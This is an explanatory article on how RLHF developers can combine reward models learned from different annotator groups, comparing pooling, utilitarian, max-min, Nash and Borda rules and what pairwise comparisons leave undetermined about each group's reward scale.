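# Welfare functions for combining the rewards of different annotator types

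## One model, several groups of annotators

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF usually fits one set of scores to everybody's judgements, but where annotators fall into groups with different preferences, a developer can learn separate scores for each group. A developer who will deploy only one language model must then combine those scores into a single objective. Welfare economics, which studies how to weigh one person's good against another's, offers several rules for doing so, called welfare functions. One adds the scores, another takes the lowest, and a third multiplies them.

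### From comparisons to a trained model

An annotator sees a prompt and two answers to it and marks the better one. To turn these comparisons into rewards, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. For a given prompt, each answer y has a reward r(y), and an annotator prefers y to y' with probability σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. If two answers have equal rewards, each is preferred half the time. An answer is preferred 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences in reward matter, since adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per answer. Developers train it so that its rewards make the annotators'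 recorded choices as probable as possible.

The next step trains the language model to earn a high reward, and here developers need a brake. The learned reward is only a proxy for what people want, and heavy optimization against it can produce repeated text, sudden switches of language or strings of special characters. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training. Write π for the policy, meaning the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, and π_ref for the reference policy. Training then maximizes

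(average of r(y) over the answers π gives) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when π often gives answers that π_ref would rarely give. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use this penalty as of 2026.

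The best policy under this objective gives answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). An advantage of one unit of reward multiplies the odds of one answer against another by about 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 7.4 when β = 0.5. Unless β is very small, the trained model therefore gives a mix of answers rather than always the one with the highest reward.

### Several types, one list of values

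*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) divides annotators into subpopulations, each with its own preferences and its own share of the whole. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly assumes a population of human types, each with a reward function, who choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry model. We call the reward function of type u its type reward, r_u, and its share of the annotators its size, w_u.

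For each annotator type u, a policy π has a type value V_u(π), which is the average of r_u over the prompts and the answers π gives to them. With k types, each policy has a list of k numbers, V_1(π) to V_k(π), and a welfare function turns the list into one number for training to maximize. Two policies with the same list count as equally good, even if they differ in other ways. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, calls this reliance on individual utility levels alone the welfarist approach.

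*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) deliberately separates the statistical task of learning each annotator type's reward from the normative choice of a welfare function. This lets the developer use the same learned rewards with any welfare function.

### What pooling does

A developer can ignore the types and fit one reward model to everybody's comparisons. This is called pooling, and it also combines preferences, but its rule for doing so is implicit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the annotators are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the resulting policy optimizes an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

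Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit implicitly ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, the derivative of the training loss with respect to the reward r(y) of any answer y is zero. This happens exactly when the model's predicted win rate for y, the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over randomly drawn alternatives z, equals y's Borda score, which is its actual win rate in the pooled population. Because the predicted win rate rises with r(y), an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

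The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and must generalize from them, so they follow Borda only roughly. Preprocessing can also change the rule. Many developers first replace the conflicting labels on a pair of answers with the majority label. Halpern and colleagues note that the fitted model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win.

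In the pooled data, the probability that y beats y' is the average of the types' own probabilities, weighted by the size of each type, though nobody decided that size should count. Chakraborty and colleagues derive from this a lower bound on the distance between the pooled reward and a given type's reward. The bound is larger for smaller types and for types with more distinctive preferences. They also show the effect in an experiment on film reviews, where most of the simulated annotators cared about positive sentiment and a minority cared about brevity. The model trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive text without regard to length.

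Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case with more at stake. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who are mostly well off. Most would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains a little, while poorer students lose information they may need to afford college.

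Pooling can also fail when no type is in the minority. Zhong and colleagues consider three answers and two parties of equal size. The first party gives A, B and C the rewards 1, ½ and 0, and the second gives them 0, ½ and 1. For any pair of answers, one party chooses the first as often as the other party chooses the second, so each answer wins half of its pooled comparisons. A single reward model therefore cannot distinguish the three answers, and chance or an arbitrary tie-break may select A or C, which gives one party a reward of 0. Keeping the party labels makes it possible to learn the two rewards separately. A rule that maximizes their product or minimum then picks B, which gives each party ½.

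The example shows that pooling discards information that some rules need, but the result has limits. The two rewards add up to 1 for every answer, so their sum cannot single out B even when both rewards are known perfectly. The result also depends on considering only policies that always give the same answer to the same prompt. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time is worth ½ to each party on average, the same as B. The differences between the rules are easier to see when the compromise is worth more than a coin toss between A and C and the groups are unequal in size.

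### Three answers and two types

In this example, one prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. Type 1 makes up 75% of the annotators and values A, B and C at 2, 1.4 and 0. Type 2 makes up the other 25% and values them at 0, 1.2 and 2. B is again the compromise, but this time each type prefers it to an even chance of A or C. A policy can mix the answers in any proportions, and its value to each type is the average of that type's values, weighted by those proportions.

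| Policy | Value to type 1 (75%) | Value to type 2 (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 0 |
| Half A, half B | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Always B | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Half B, half C | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Always C | 0 | 2 |
| Half A, half C | 1 | 1 |
| One third each | 1.13 | 1.07 |

The attainable pairs of values fill a triangle with corners at (2, 0), (1.4, 1.2) and (0, 2), where the first coordinate is type 1's value and the second is type 2's.

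One policy Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good for every type and strictly better for at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no attainable policy dominates it. "Always B" dominates "half A, half C" because its rewards of 1.4 and 1.2 both exceed 1, and it also dominates the equal mix of all three answers. The Pareto-optimal policies are the mixes of A with B and the mixes of B with C, which form the two upper edges of the triangle. Any policy that gives both A and C with some probability is worse for both types than some other policy.

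As Endriss observes, this test requires neither comparing different people's utilities nor measuring how strong their preferences are. "Always A" is Pareto optimal although it gives type 2 its worst answer every time, and so is "always C", which does the same to three quarters of the annotators. Along the edge from A to B, type 2 gains 2 units for each unit that type 1 gives up, while from B to C it gains only about 0.57. Pareto optimality doesn't determine which point along these edges a developer should choose.

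If the annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts and every pair of answers comes up equally often, A beats a randomly drawn rival 62% of the time, B 57% and C 32%, so the pooled reward ranks A first. If the two types were equal in size, it would rank B first. A overtakes B once type 1 makes up more than about 66% of the annotators. Pooling can therefore lead to either a compromise answer or the majority's preferred answer, depending on the sizes of the types and how much each likes the compromise. Halpern and colleagues stress the first effect, because a Borda ranking rewards broad acceptability and so tends to raise compromise answers, while Chakraborty and colleagues stress the second.

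The KL penalty holds the policy inside the triangle, because the trained policy keeps some of the reference policy's probability on C. Suppose the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time and β = 1. Training on type 1's reward alone then yields A 59% of the time, B 33% and C 8%, with values of about 1.64 for type 1 and 0.55 for type 2. A mix of only A and B could give type 1 the same 1.64 and type 2 about 0.71. Comparing the welfare functions themselves is simplest when β is close to zero, so that the developer can choose any mix with almost no penalty.

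### A family of welfare functions

The sum, the product and the minimum look like unrelated ideas, but all three belong to one family. Economists call it the isoelastic family, and mathematicians know its members as power means. In the weighted form that Cousins (2021) uses in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, the welfare of a list of values v_1, …, v_k with weights w_1, …, w_k that add up to 1 is

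W_p(v) = (w_1·v_1^p + … + w_k·v_k^p)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the weighted average, which ranks policies in the same order as the weighted sum. As p approaches 0 it becomes the weighted geometric mean, v_1^(w_1) × … × v_k^(w_k). With equal weights, this ranks policies in the same order as the product of the values. As p approaches minus infinity it approaches the smallest value.

Lowering p increases the penalty for inequality. Endriss compares the list (4, 4) with the list (2, 6), which has the same total. With equal weights, (4, 4) scores 4 at every p, while (2, 6) scores 4 at p = 1, about 3.46 at p = 0, 3 at p = −1 and 2 as p approaches minus infinity. Above p = 1, unequal lists score higher than equal ones with the same total, and at plus infinity only the best-off person counts. Armstrong and Mattei (2026) use the same family to judge voting rules in *Optimal Voting*. They include the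 plus-infinity case mainly for completeness and describe it as largely representing unfairness.

Cousins derives the family from a few conditions. Raising a group's value must raise welfare, and swapping the groups' names must make no difference. Small changes in the values must not cause jumps in the ranking. Groups that fare equally under two options must not affect the choice between them, and multiplying all values by the same factor must not change the ranking. Any welfare function that meets these conditions ranks lists of values as some power mean does. A further condition, the Pigou-Dalton principle, says that welfare must never fall when values move closer together around an unchanged average, which limits p to 1 or below. The minimum is the limiting case, and it meets the first condition only weakly, because raising a better-off group's value leaves it unchanged.

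These conditions narrow the choice of welfare function but don't determine p or the weights. Cousins suggests that the weights can represent group sizes. Zhong and colleagues give every party the same weight and describe this as a normative choice. The weights don't affect the minimum, as long as none is zero.

The rules for combining type rewards can each be put in a line:

- The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum of the type values, with or without weights for size.
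- The egalitarian or max-min rule maximizes the lowest type value.
- The Nash rule maximizes the product of the type values, often after subtracting from each its disagreement point, the value that type would get if the types agreed on no joint policy.
- Proportional rules give each type an influence on the policy in line with its size.
- Ranking-based rules, such as Borda, use only the order in which people place the answers.

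Comparisons alone don't provide enough information for the first three rules. The figures 2, 1.4 and 0 depend on a choice of zero and unit for type 1, and weighing them against type 2's figures requires the two scales to match. If they do, the developer must then choose a point on the bent line that runs from A through B to C. This means deciding how much of type 1's value it is right to give up for the sake of type 2, when type 1 has three times as many people.

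## What comparisons reveal about each type's reward, and what they leave open

The example of three answers treated type 1's rewards of 2, 1.4 and 0 as known, but in practice a developer has to infer them from comparisons by type 1's annotators. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, enough comparisons reveal the order of the answers and the relative size of the gaps between them. In the example, B lies 0.6 below A and 1.4 above C, so the developer would learn that the gap from B to C is a little over twice the gap from A to B. The comparisons don't reveal where zero lies, and they reveal the size of the unit only if the developer assumes something about how consistently people choose.

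### The missing zero

Because only differences in reward matter, a constant added to all of a type's rewards leaves no trace in its choices, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt and from type to type. Write r_u(x, y) for type u's reward for answer y to prompt x, and c_u(x) for the constant. The probability that a member of the type prefers y to y' is then

σ([r_u(x, y) + c_u(x)] − [r_u(x, y') + c_u(x)]) = σ(r_u(x, y) − r_u(x, y')).

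The constant cancels because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, and collecting more comparisons doesn't help.

The constant also drops out when a developer trains a policy on one type's reward alone. It multiplies exp(r/β) by the same factor for every answer to a prompt, and that factor cancels when the probabilities are normalized to add up to 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, also leaves the constant undetermined. The reward that a DPO-trained policy implies is β·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and *TODO: Enhancing LLM Alignment with Ternary Preferences* (2024) shows in its derivation that this term is absent from the training loss.

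The constant starts to matter when types are combined. It adds the average of c_u(x) over the prompts to V_u(π) for every policy, so the type's ranking of policies stays the same but the values themselves change. Under "always B", type 1 had a value of 1.4 and type 2 a value of 1.2, but a developer cannot conclude that type 2 is worse off, because the comparisons would fit equally well if type 2's value were 4.2.

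The problem grows if the developer applies the welfare function to single answers instead of to averages. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines the types' rewards for each answer into one number, and the policy then maximizes the average of that number. Each type now has a separate unknown constant for every prompt, so a rule that depends on reward levels could favour type 1 on one prompt and type 2 on the next without anything in the data to justify the change.

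### The missing unit

The Bradley-Terry model puts reward gaps on a common scale by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy. If members of a type choose y over y' with probability p, the fitted gap is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so a win rate of 88% always gives a fitted gap of about 2. But if the type's true utility for an answer is v(y), and its members choose y with probability σ(s·(v(y) − v(y'))), where s is their sensitivity to differences in utility, then only the product s·v affects their choices. A utility gap of 2 with a sensitivity of 1 gives a win rate of about 88%, and so does a gap of 1 with a sensitivity of 2. A large fitted gap can therefore mean that people care a great deal, or that they read carefully and rarely make mistakes.

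This ambiguity can change which answer the utilitarian rule picks. With equal weights, the two types' rewards in the example sum to 2 for A, 2.6 for B and 2 for C, so the rule picks B. If everyone had felt the same about the answers but type 2's annotators had chosen twice as consistently, type 2's fitted rewards would be 0, 2.4 and 4. The sums would then be 2, 3.8 and 4, and the rule would pick C.

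*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies the general version of this problem. Any method that infers a reward from behaviour needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's choices depend on their rewards. Under most such models, several reward functions fit the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate also recount a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who proved that learning the reward and the behavioural model together from one stream of behaviour always admits degenerate solutions, even with a preference for simple explanations. Information about sensitivity therefore has to come from something other than the choices.

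### What else moves the fitted scale

A developer who accepts log-odds as the unit may still not get a stable scale, particularly for types whose members nearly always agree. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) gives the best-fitting reward gap between two answers, after repeated comparisons of that pair, as the logarithm of wins over losses, divided by the sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 1, nine wins out of ten give a gap of 2.2, and 99 out of 100 give 4.6. If one answer wins every time, the fitted gap is infinite.

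Real reward models give finite rewards because of how developers train them. Suppose all of a type's comparisons of two answers favour the same one, and the developer adds a penalty of (λ/2)·g² to the average loss, where g is the fitted reward gap between the answers. The gap then settles at about 3.4 if λ = 0.01 and at about 5.2 if λ = 0.001. Without a penalty, gradient descent keeps widening the gap, by roughly 2.3 for each tenfold increase in training. The scale of such a type's reward therefore depends largely on the training settings. A developer who fits a separate model to each type can accidentally give the types different scales by using more data or more training steps for some than for others.

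Features of the answers can have a similar effect. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) normalizes rewards by answer length. In this setting, variation in length can affect the fitted scale even when the normalized reward differences and the strength of preference stay the same. The paper therefore doesn't treat the fitted scale as a measure of annotation noise.

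### Disagreement left inside a type

The two-type example also assumed that all members of a type share one reward function. Suppose that, for one pair of answers, half of a type prefers y by 4 log-odds and the other half is indifferent. The first half chooses y 98.2% of the time and the indifferent half 50%, so the type chooses y 74.1% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. But the members' average reward gap is 2, which would produce a win rate of 88% if every member had that gap.

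This loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens at the top, so strong preferences raise the win rate by less than their size would suggest. If the keen half preferred y by 20 log-odds instead of 4, the average gap would rise to 10, but the win rate would reach only 75% and the fitted gap 1.10. A type with hidden disagreement can therefore get a smaller fitted gap than a uniform type whose members care no more on average, and it will then count for less in a sum of fitted rewards. Splitting it into two types would restore the lost strength, so the number of types a developer chooses also affects the scale.

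The example shows that comparisons don't determine average reward. A type whose members all have a gap of 1.05 and a type split between 4 and 0 produce the same data, though one average is almost twice the other. Halpern and colleagues state the general result that populations with different average rewards can have identical win rates unless the curve from reward gaps to choice probabilities is a straight line. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences.

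The error can reverse the order of two answers. If a quarter of the annotators prefer y by 4 and three quarters prefer y' by 1, y's average reward is higher by 0.25, yet y wins only 45% of its comparisons. Aiyer and Shao cite this possible reversal as the reason that collecting one comparison each from more people doesn't solve the problem.

A developer can check for hidden disagreement by giving the same person the same comparison twice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that two annotators disagree with each other more often than one annotator contradicts their own earlier answer, and that the gap between the two rates measures exactly how much stable preferences vary between people. In the type split between 4 and 0, two random members disagree 38% of the time, while one member asked twice gives different answers 27% of the time. In a uniform type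 with the same win rate, both figures would be 38%. The test requires people to answer afresh the second time, because annotators who remember their earlier answer would make preferences look more stable than they are.

No such test is possible with single anonymous choices. A 50% win rate could come from a type whose members all choose at random, a type divided into two firm camps, or a type whose members see no difference but have to pick something. Saravanan and colleagues show that no analysis of single choices can separate these cases better than guessing. Repeating the questions reveals the firm camps, but telling random choice from hidden ties requires an option to decline.

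### One comparison per annotator, or two

So far we have assumed that the developer knows which type made each comparison. If the data don't record this, the developer must infer the types from patterns in each person's choices, which requires more than one choice per person.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this in a few lines. They describe each answer by a list of features, such as relevance or style, and each annotator by a list of weights θ on those features. An annotator's reward is the weighted sum. Suppose half the population has weights θ and the other half has −θ. For any pair of answers, if z is the reward gap for the first half, then −z is the gap for the second, and the win rate is

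½σ(z) + ½σ(−z) = ½.

The result is ½ for every pair and every θ, so if each annotator makes only one comparison, no number of annotators can reveal what the two halves disagree about.

Single comparisons may not give a developer enough information to apply some welfare functions. Suppose half the people in one town want short, formal answers and half want long, casual ones, while in a second town half want short, casual answers and half want long, formal ones. If each person makes one comparison, every answer wins half the time in both towns. The sum of rewards is also the same for every answer in both. But a short, formal answer delights half of the first town and annoys the rest, while everyone in the second town likes one of its features and dislikes the other, so the two cancel out. A developer using a rule that protects the worst-off should avoid this answer in the first town and could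 choose it in the second, but can't tell from single comparisons which town it is.

Asking each person two questions distinguishes the two towns. If people always choose what they prefer and the developer asks each person about length and then formality, half the people in the first town answer "short" and "formal", while nobody in the second does. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights in their model, including how unequal people's utilities are. They also extend their multi-question results to noisy choices, such as those of the Bradley-Terry model. Chidambaram and colleagues achieve a similar goal by asking each person to choose one of three answers.

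Ge and colleagues also find that one comparison per person is enough to maximize the sum, which at first seems to contradict the impossibility of learning average reward. Their proof uses symmetry. If one person were asked about every possible combination of features, the average of the combinations they favoured would point in the direction of their weights θ, and its length would be the same for everybody. Averaging the favoured combinations over a population in which each person answers one random question therefore gives the average θ, up to a known factor, which gives the average utility of any answer.

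The assumptions explain the apparent contradiction. Ge and colleagues give every person's weight vector the same length, which settles the missing unit by convention and means nobody can care more overall than anyone else. They also assume that the developer can find a pair of answers whose features differ in exactly any chosen direction. One question per person then provides the information needed for the sum of rewards, but still none about inequality.

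Aiyer and Shao allow a person's preferences on one task to be unrelated to their preferences on another. Two comparisons are then no longer enough, and the developer must repeat the same comparison with the same person on the same task. To rank alternatives whose average utilities differ by at least Δ, the number of repeats needed grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), and no method can do better in general.

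One of their estimators shows the reason. It replaces the logarithm of wins over losses with a difference of harmonic numbers, H_wins − H_losses, where H_k = 1 + ½ + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0. This difference is always finite. If each person repeats the comparison d times, its average over many people is the sum of the first d terms of an infinite series for the true average gap. When half the population has a gap of 4 and half a gap of 0, the true average is 2, but the estimate averages about 0.7 with two repeats, 1.4 with ten and 1.9 with fifty. All these results require everyone to have the same known sensitivity.

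Few datasets contain so many repeated questions to one person. Aiyer and Shao note that in January 2024 the public comparison site now called LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Grouping annotators into types gets around this shortage only to the extent that members of a type share a reward function, because their answers can then stand in for repeated answers from one person.

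### Which rules depend on the missing zero and unit

When the types are known and uniform, only the shift and scale of each type's reward remain open. The table shows the earlier example with A, B and C in this case, with type 2's rewards changed in two ways that that type's comparisons cannot rule out. Adding 3 turns 0, 1.2 and 2 into 3, 4.2 and 5, while doubling turns them into 0, 2.4 and 4. The KL penalty is close to zero. All the rules weight the types equally except Borda, which weights them 75 to 25 because equal weights would produce a three-way tie.

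| Rule | Original choice | Type 2 plus 3 | Type 2 doubled | Choice depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | B | B | C | scale |
| Max-min | 91% B, 9% C | A | 33% A, 67% B | shift and scale |
| Product, with zero fixed | B | 58% A, 42% B | B | shift |
| Product of gains over an equal mix of A, B and C | 99% B, 1% C | 99% B, 1% C | 99% B, 1% C | neither |
| Borda, from each type's order | A | A | A | neither |

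Adding a constant to one type's reward raises the sum by the same amount for every policy, so it cannot affect which policy is chosen. Multiplying that reward by a factor can affect the choice, because it is equivalent to multiplying the type's weight by that factor. Max-min compares reward levels across types to find the worst-off, so either change can alter its choice. In the product, a factor multiplies every policy's score equally and leaves the choice unchanged, but a constant can alter it by changing the ratios between policies' scores. If the product instead uses each type's gain over a disagreement policy, here the equal mix, the constant cancels in the subtraction, so neither change affects the choice.

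Borda stays the same because neither change affects how a type ranks the answers. A Borda count of the actual votes also stays the same. But a developer who recomputes win rates from rescaled rewards, still using a sensitivity of 1, will get different win rates and perhaps a different winner.

When the KL penalty is substantial, the scale of the rewards also affects how strongly the penalty counts. Under the sum rule, doubling everyone's rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight β. The Nash rule avoids this if it maximizes the logarithm of the product, because multiplying a type's rewards by a then only adds the constant log a.

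### Common and separate changes

These tests are stricter than some axioms with similar names. Park and colleagues require translation independence, which concerns one constant added to everybody's reward. Together with conditions such as symmetry and the Pigou-Dalton principle, it leads them to rules of the form

(1/α) · log(average of exp(α·r_u) over the annotators).

At α = 0 this rule becomes the ordinary average, and as α approaches minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Adding a constant to everyone's reward changes the result by the same amount. But adding a constant c to type u's reward alone multiplies that type's term by exp(αc). With α = −1, adding 3 shrinks the term to a twentieth of its size, so that type has almost no influence on the result. Multiplying everyone's rewards by k has the same effect on the choice as replacing α with kα, so how much the rule favours the worse-off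 depends on the unit of reward.

Conversely, the isoelastic family's rankings stay the same when every type's reward is multiplied by a common positive factor, but generally change when a common constant is added. Park and colleagues draw this contrast with the rules that Zhong and colleagues use, and observe that the Nash product becomes translation independent if each person's minimum reward is subtracted first. Max-min rankings are unaffected by a common factor or a common constant, but can change when each type has its own factor or constant. Comparisons leave a separate shift and scale undetermined for every type, so being unaffected by common changes gives little protection.

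### What each degree of comparability permits

Welfare economists worked out the consequences of these ambiguities long before reward models existed. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a social ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, avoiding a dictator and ranking any two options only by how individuals rank those two. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen showed that replacing the rankings with numerical utilities doesn't remove the impossibility if each person's utilities can still be shifted and rescaled separately. Sen's result applies to type rewards learned from comparisons, because comparisons leave each type's reward open to the same separate shifting and rescaling.

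Around 1980, Kevin Roberts and others worked out which rules satisfy Arrow's other conditions when welfare can be compared between people. If levels can be compared but differences cannot, a rule that treats everyone alike must, apart from ties, rank options by the welfare of the person at one fixed position between worst-off and best-off. Max-min uses the worst-off position. If differences can be compared but levels cannot, the rule must rank options by a weighted sum of welfare, again apart from ties. If both can be compared, more rules are possible, including mixtures of the average and the minimum.

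The Nash product measured from a disagreement policy and the Borda count are not dictatorial, and their rankings do not change when each type's reward is shifted or rescaled separately. Sen's result does not rule them out because they drop its condition that the ranking of two options depend only on those two options. Changing the disagreement policy can reverse the Nash ranking of two other policies, and adding a new answer to the list can reverse the Borda ranking of two existing answers.

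Summing the types' rewards requires only a common unit, which a developer gets by assuming that all types choose with the same sensitivity. Max-min also requires a common zero, which comparisons cannot supply even under that assumption, so a developer who takes the lowest fitted value must decide separately what counts as types being equally well off.

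## Adding up the rewards: the utilitarian view

The utilitarian rule counts a unit of reward equally, whichever type receives it. With size weighting, it maximizes w_1·V_1(π) + … + w_k·V_k(π), where w_u is type u's share of the annotators. In the example with three answers, switching from "always A" to "always B" lowers type 1's reward by 0.6 and raises type 2's by 1.2. Type 1 has three times as many people, so the weighted loss (0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45) exceeds the weighted gain (0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30), and "always A" scores higher under the rule. Defenders of the sum base their arguments on how a consistent decision-maker treats risk and on how little can be learned about rewards from comparisons.

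### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi proved that anyone who treats risk consistently and respects unanimous judgements must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this theorem as the usual technical argument for aggregating preferences in AI alignment. The paper also argues that non-utilitarian rules may often work better in practice, even for people who accept the weighted sum as an ideal.

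The theorem concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. A policy is a lottery over answers, so the theorem carries over directly. It has three premises:

- Each type ranks policies as expected utility theory requires: it gives every answer a utility and prefers the policy with the higher average utility.
- The developer's own ranking of policies also follows expected utility theory.
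- If every type finds two policies equally good, so does the developer. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

It follows that the developer's score for a policy is a weighted sum of the type values plus a constant. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) gives a simple proof. By Pareto indifference, two policies with the same list of type values get the same score, so the score depends only on the list. If the developer mixes two policies half and half, the mixture's list of values is halfway between the two original lists, and by the second premise its score must be halfway between the two original scores. The same holds for every other proportion, and only a linear function of the values plus a constant has this property.

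Max-min breaks the second premise. In expected utility theory, a mix of two equally good options is as good as either. Max-min ranks "always A" and "always C" equally, because each leaves one type with 0, but it ranks an even mix of the two higher, because the mix gives each type 1. The unweighted product fails in the same way. Some critics reject the premise rather than these rules. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a coin toss can be better than either certain outcome because it gives everyone a fair chance. A utilitarian can reply that after the toss one side still has everything and the other nothing. That reply is weaker for a deployed model, because it answers similar prompts many times and an even mix gives each type its favourite answer half the time.

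The theorem also requires everybody to use the same probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out. The policy fixes the probabilities of the answers, but types can still disagree about whether a medical treatment recommended in an answer will work, and the theorem may then fail. Small departures from the Pareto condition matter less. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers a decision-maker whose utility for a unanimously favoured option may fall below that of its rival, but by no more than ε. The decision-maker's utility function then differs from some weighted sum by at most ε/2.

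The premises do not determine the weights. Pareto indifference alone even allows a weight to be zero or negative. To make every weight positive, the developer must also prefer any policy that is better for one type and no worse for the others. Requiring that the types' names make no difference leads to equal weights, but only once their utilities share a unit. Without a common unit, a weighted and an unweighted sum differ only in notation, because anyone can build the weights into the arbitrary units of the individual scales, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) observe in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

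Amartya Sen objected that the theorem has little to do with utilitarianism, because its utilities describe how people choose under risk and need not measure how well off they are. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) answers him by starting with a classical utilitarian who already adds up well-being when outcomes are certain. If this person's ranking extends to lotteries in a way that meets the theorem's premises, then the well-being figures must be the same as the risk-based utilities, up to a choice of zero and unit. Anyone else who accepts the premises must then maximize a weighted sum of well-being, though the weights may be unequal.

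A similar gap separates type rewards from the theorem's utilities. The rewards come from how consistently annotators choose between two definite answers, while the utilities come from choices between lotteries. Defining a type's value as its average reward assumes that the two agree. If annotators would rather have a reliably adequate answer than an even chance of an excellent or a useless one, the average reward can misstate their preferences between policies. Ordinary comparison data cannot show this, because annotators never choose between policies.

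### The average reward as a training target

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* derives the sum without assuming anything about risk. It considers rules that combine the types' rewards for an answer into one number, and requires a rule to rank the answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. This requirement is strict because each type's reward can shift by an unknown constant. The paper proves that, under weak regularity conditions, only a weighted sum plus a constant meets it. The minimum and the product of the raw rewards do not.

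The result uses the scale that the Bradley-Terry model gives each reward, so it doesn't solve the problem of the missing unit. It also covers only rules that score an answer from the rewards for that answer alone. It therefore doesn't apply to the Borda count, which depends on the rival answers, or to a product of gains over a disagreement policy. Among weighted sums, the paper favours counting every person equally, but accepts that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

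The sum has a practical advantage too. Averaging over answers and adding over types can happen in either order, so

w_1·V_1(π) + … + w_k·V_k(π) = average of [w_1·r_1(y) + … + w_k·r_k(y)] over the answers π gives.

The expression in brackets is an ordinary reward, so a developer can compute it for each answer and train on it with existing RLHF software. The minimum or product of the type values doesn't give each answer a fixed score, because it depends on averages over all the policy's answers.

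With the KL penalty, the best policy for this combined reward is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((w_1·r_1(y) + … + w_k·r_k(y))/β).

Write π_u for the policy that would suit type u alone, so that π_u(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r_u(y)/β). Raise each π_u(y) to the power w_u and multiply the results. If the weights add up to 1, the powers of π_ref(y) multiply to π_ref(y) itself, and the exponents add up to the weighted sum of rewards over β. Therefore

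π*(y) ∝ π_1(y)^(w_1) × … × π_k(y)^(w_k).

The utilitarian policy is the weighted geometric mean of the policies that the types would choose for themselves, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1.

With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, type 1's own policy gives A, B and C 59%, 33% and 8% of the time, as before. Type 2's gives them 9%, 28% and 63% of the time. The geometric mean of the two policies, with weights of 75% and 25%, gives A 45% of the time and B 39%. Choosing one of the two policies at random with the same weights would give B only 32% of the time. The geometric mean favours answers that both types find tolerable, and a strong objection from either type can make an answer much less likely. If type 2 valued A at −20 instead of 0, A's odds against the other answers would fall by a factor of about 150, even though type 2 has only a quarter of the weight.

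### Training without separate reward models

A developer might want to learn the same policy directly from comparisons, as DPO does for a single reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* studies this for data in which one member of every type judges each pair of answers. It finds a consistent training loss, meaning one that leads to the policy that is best for the average reward, given enough data. The loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree.

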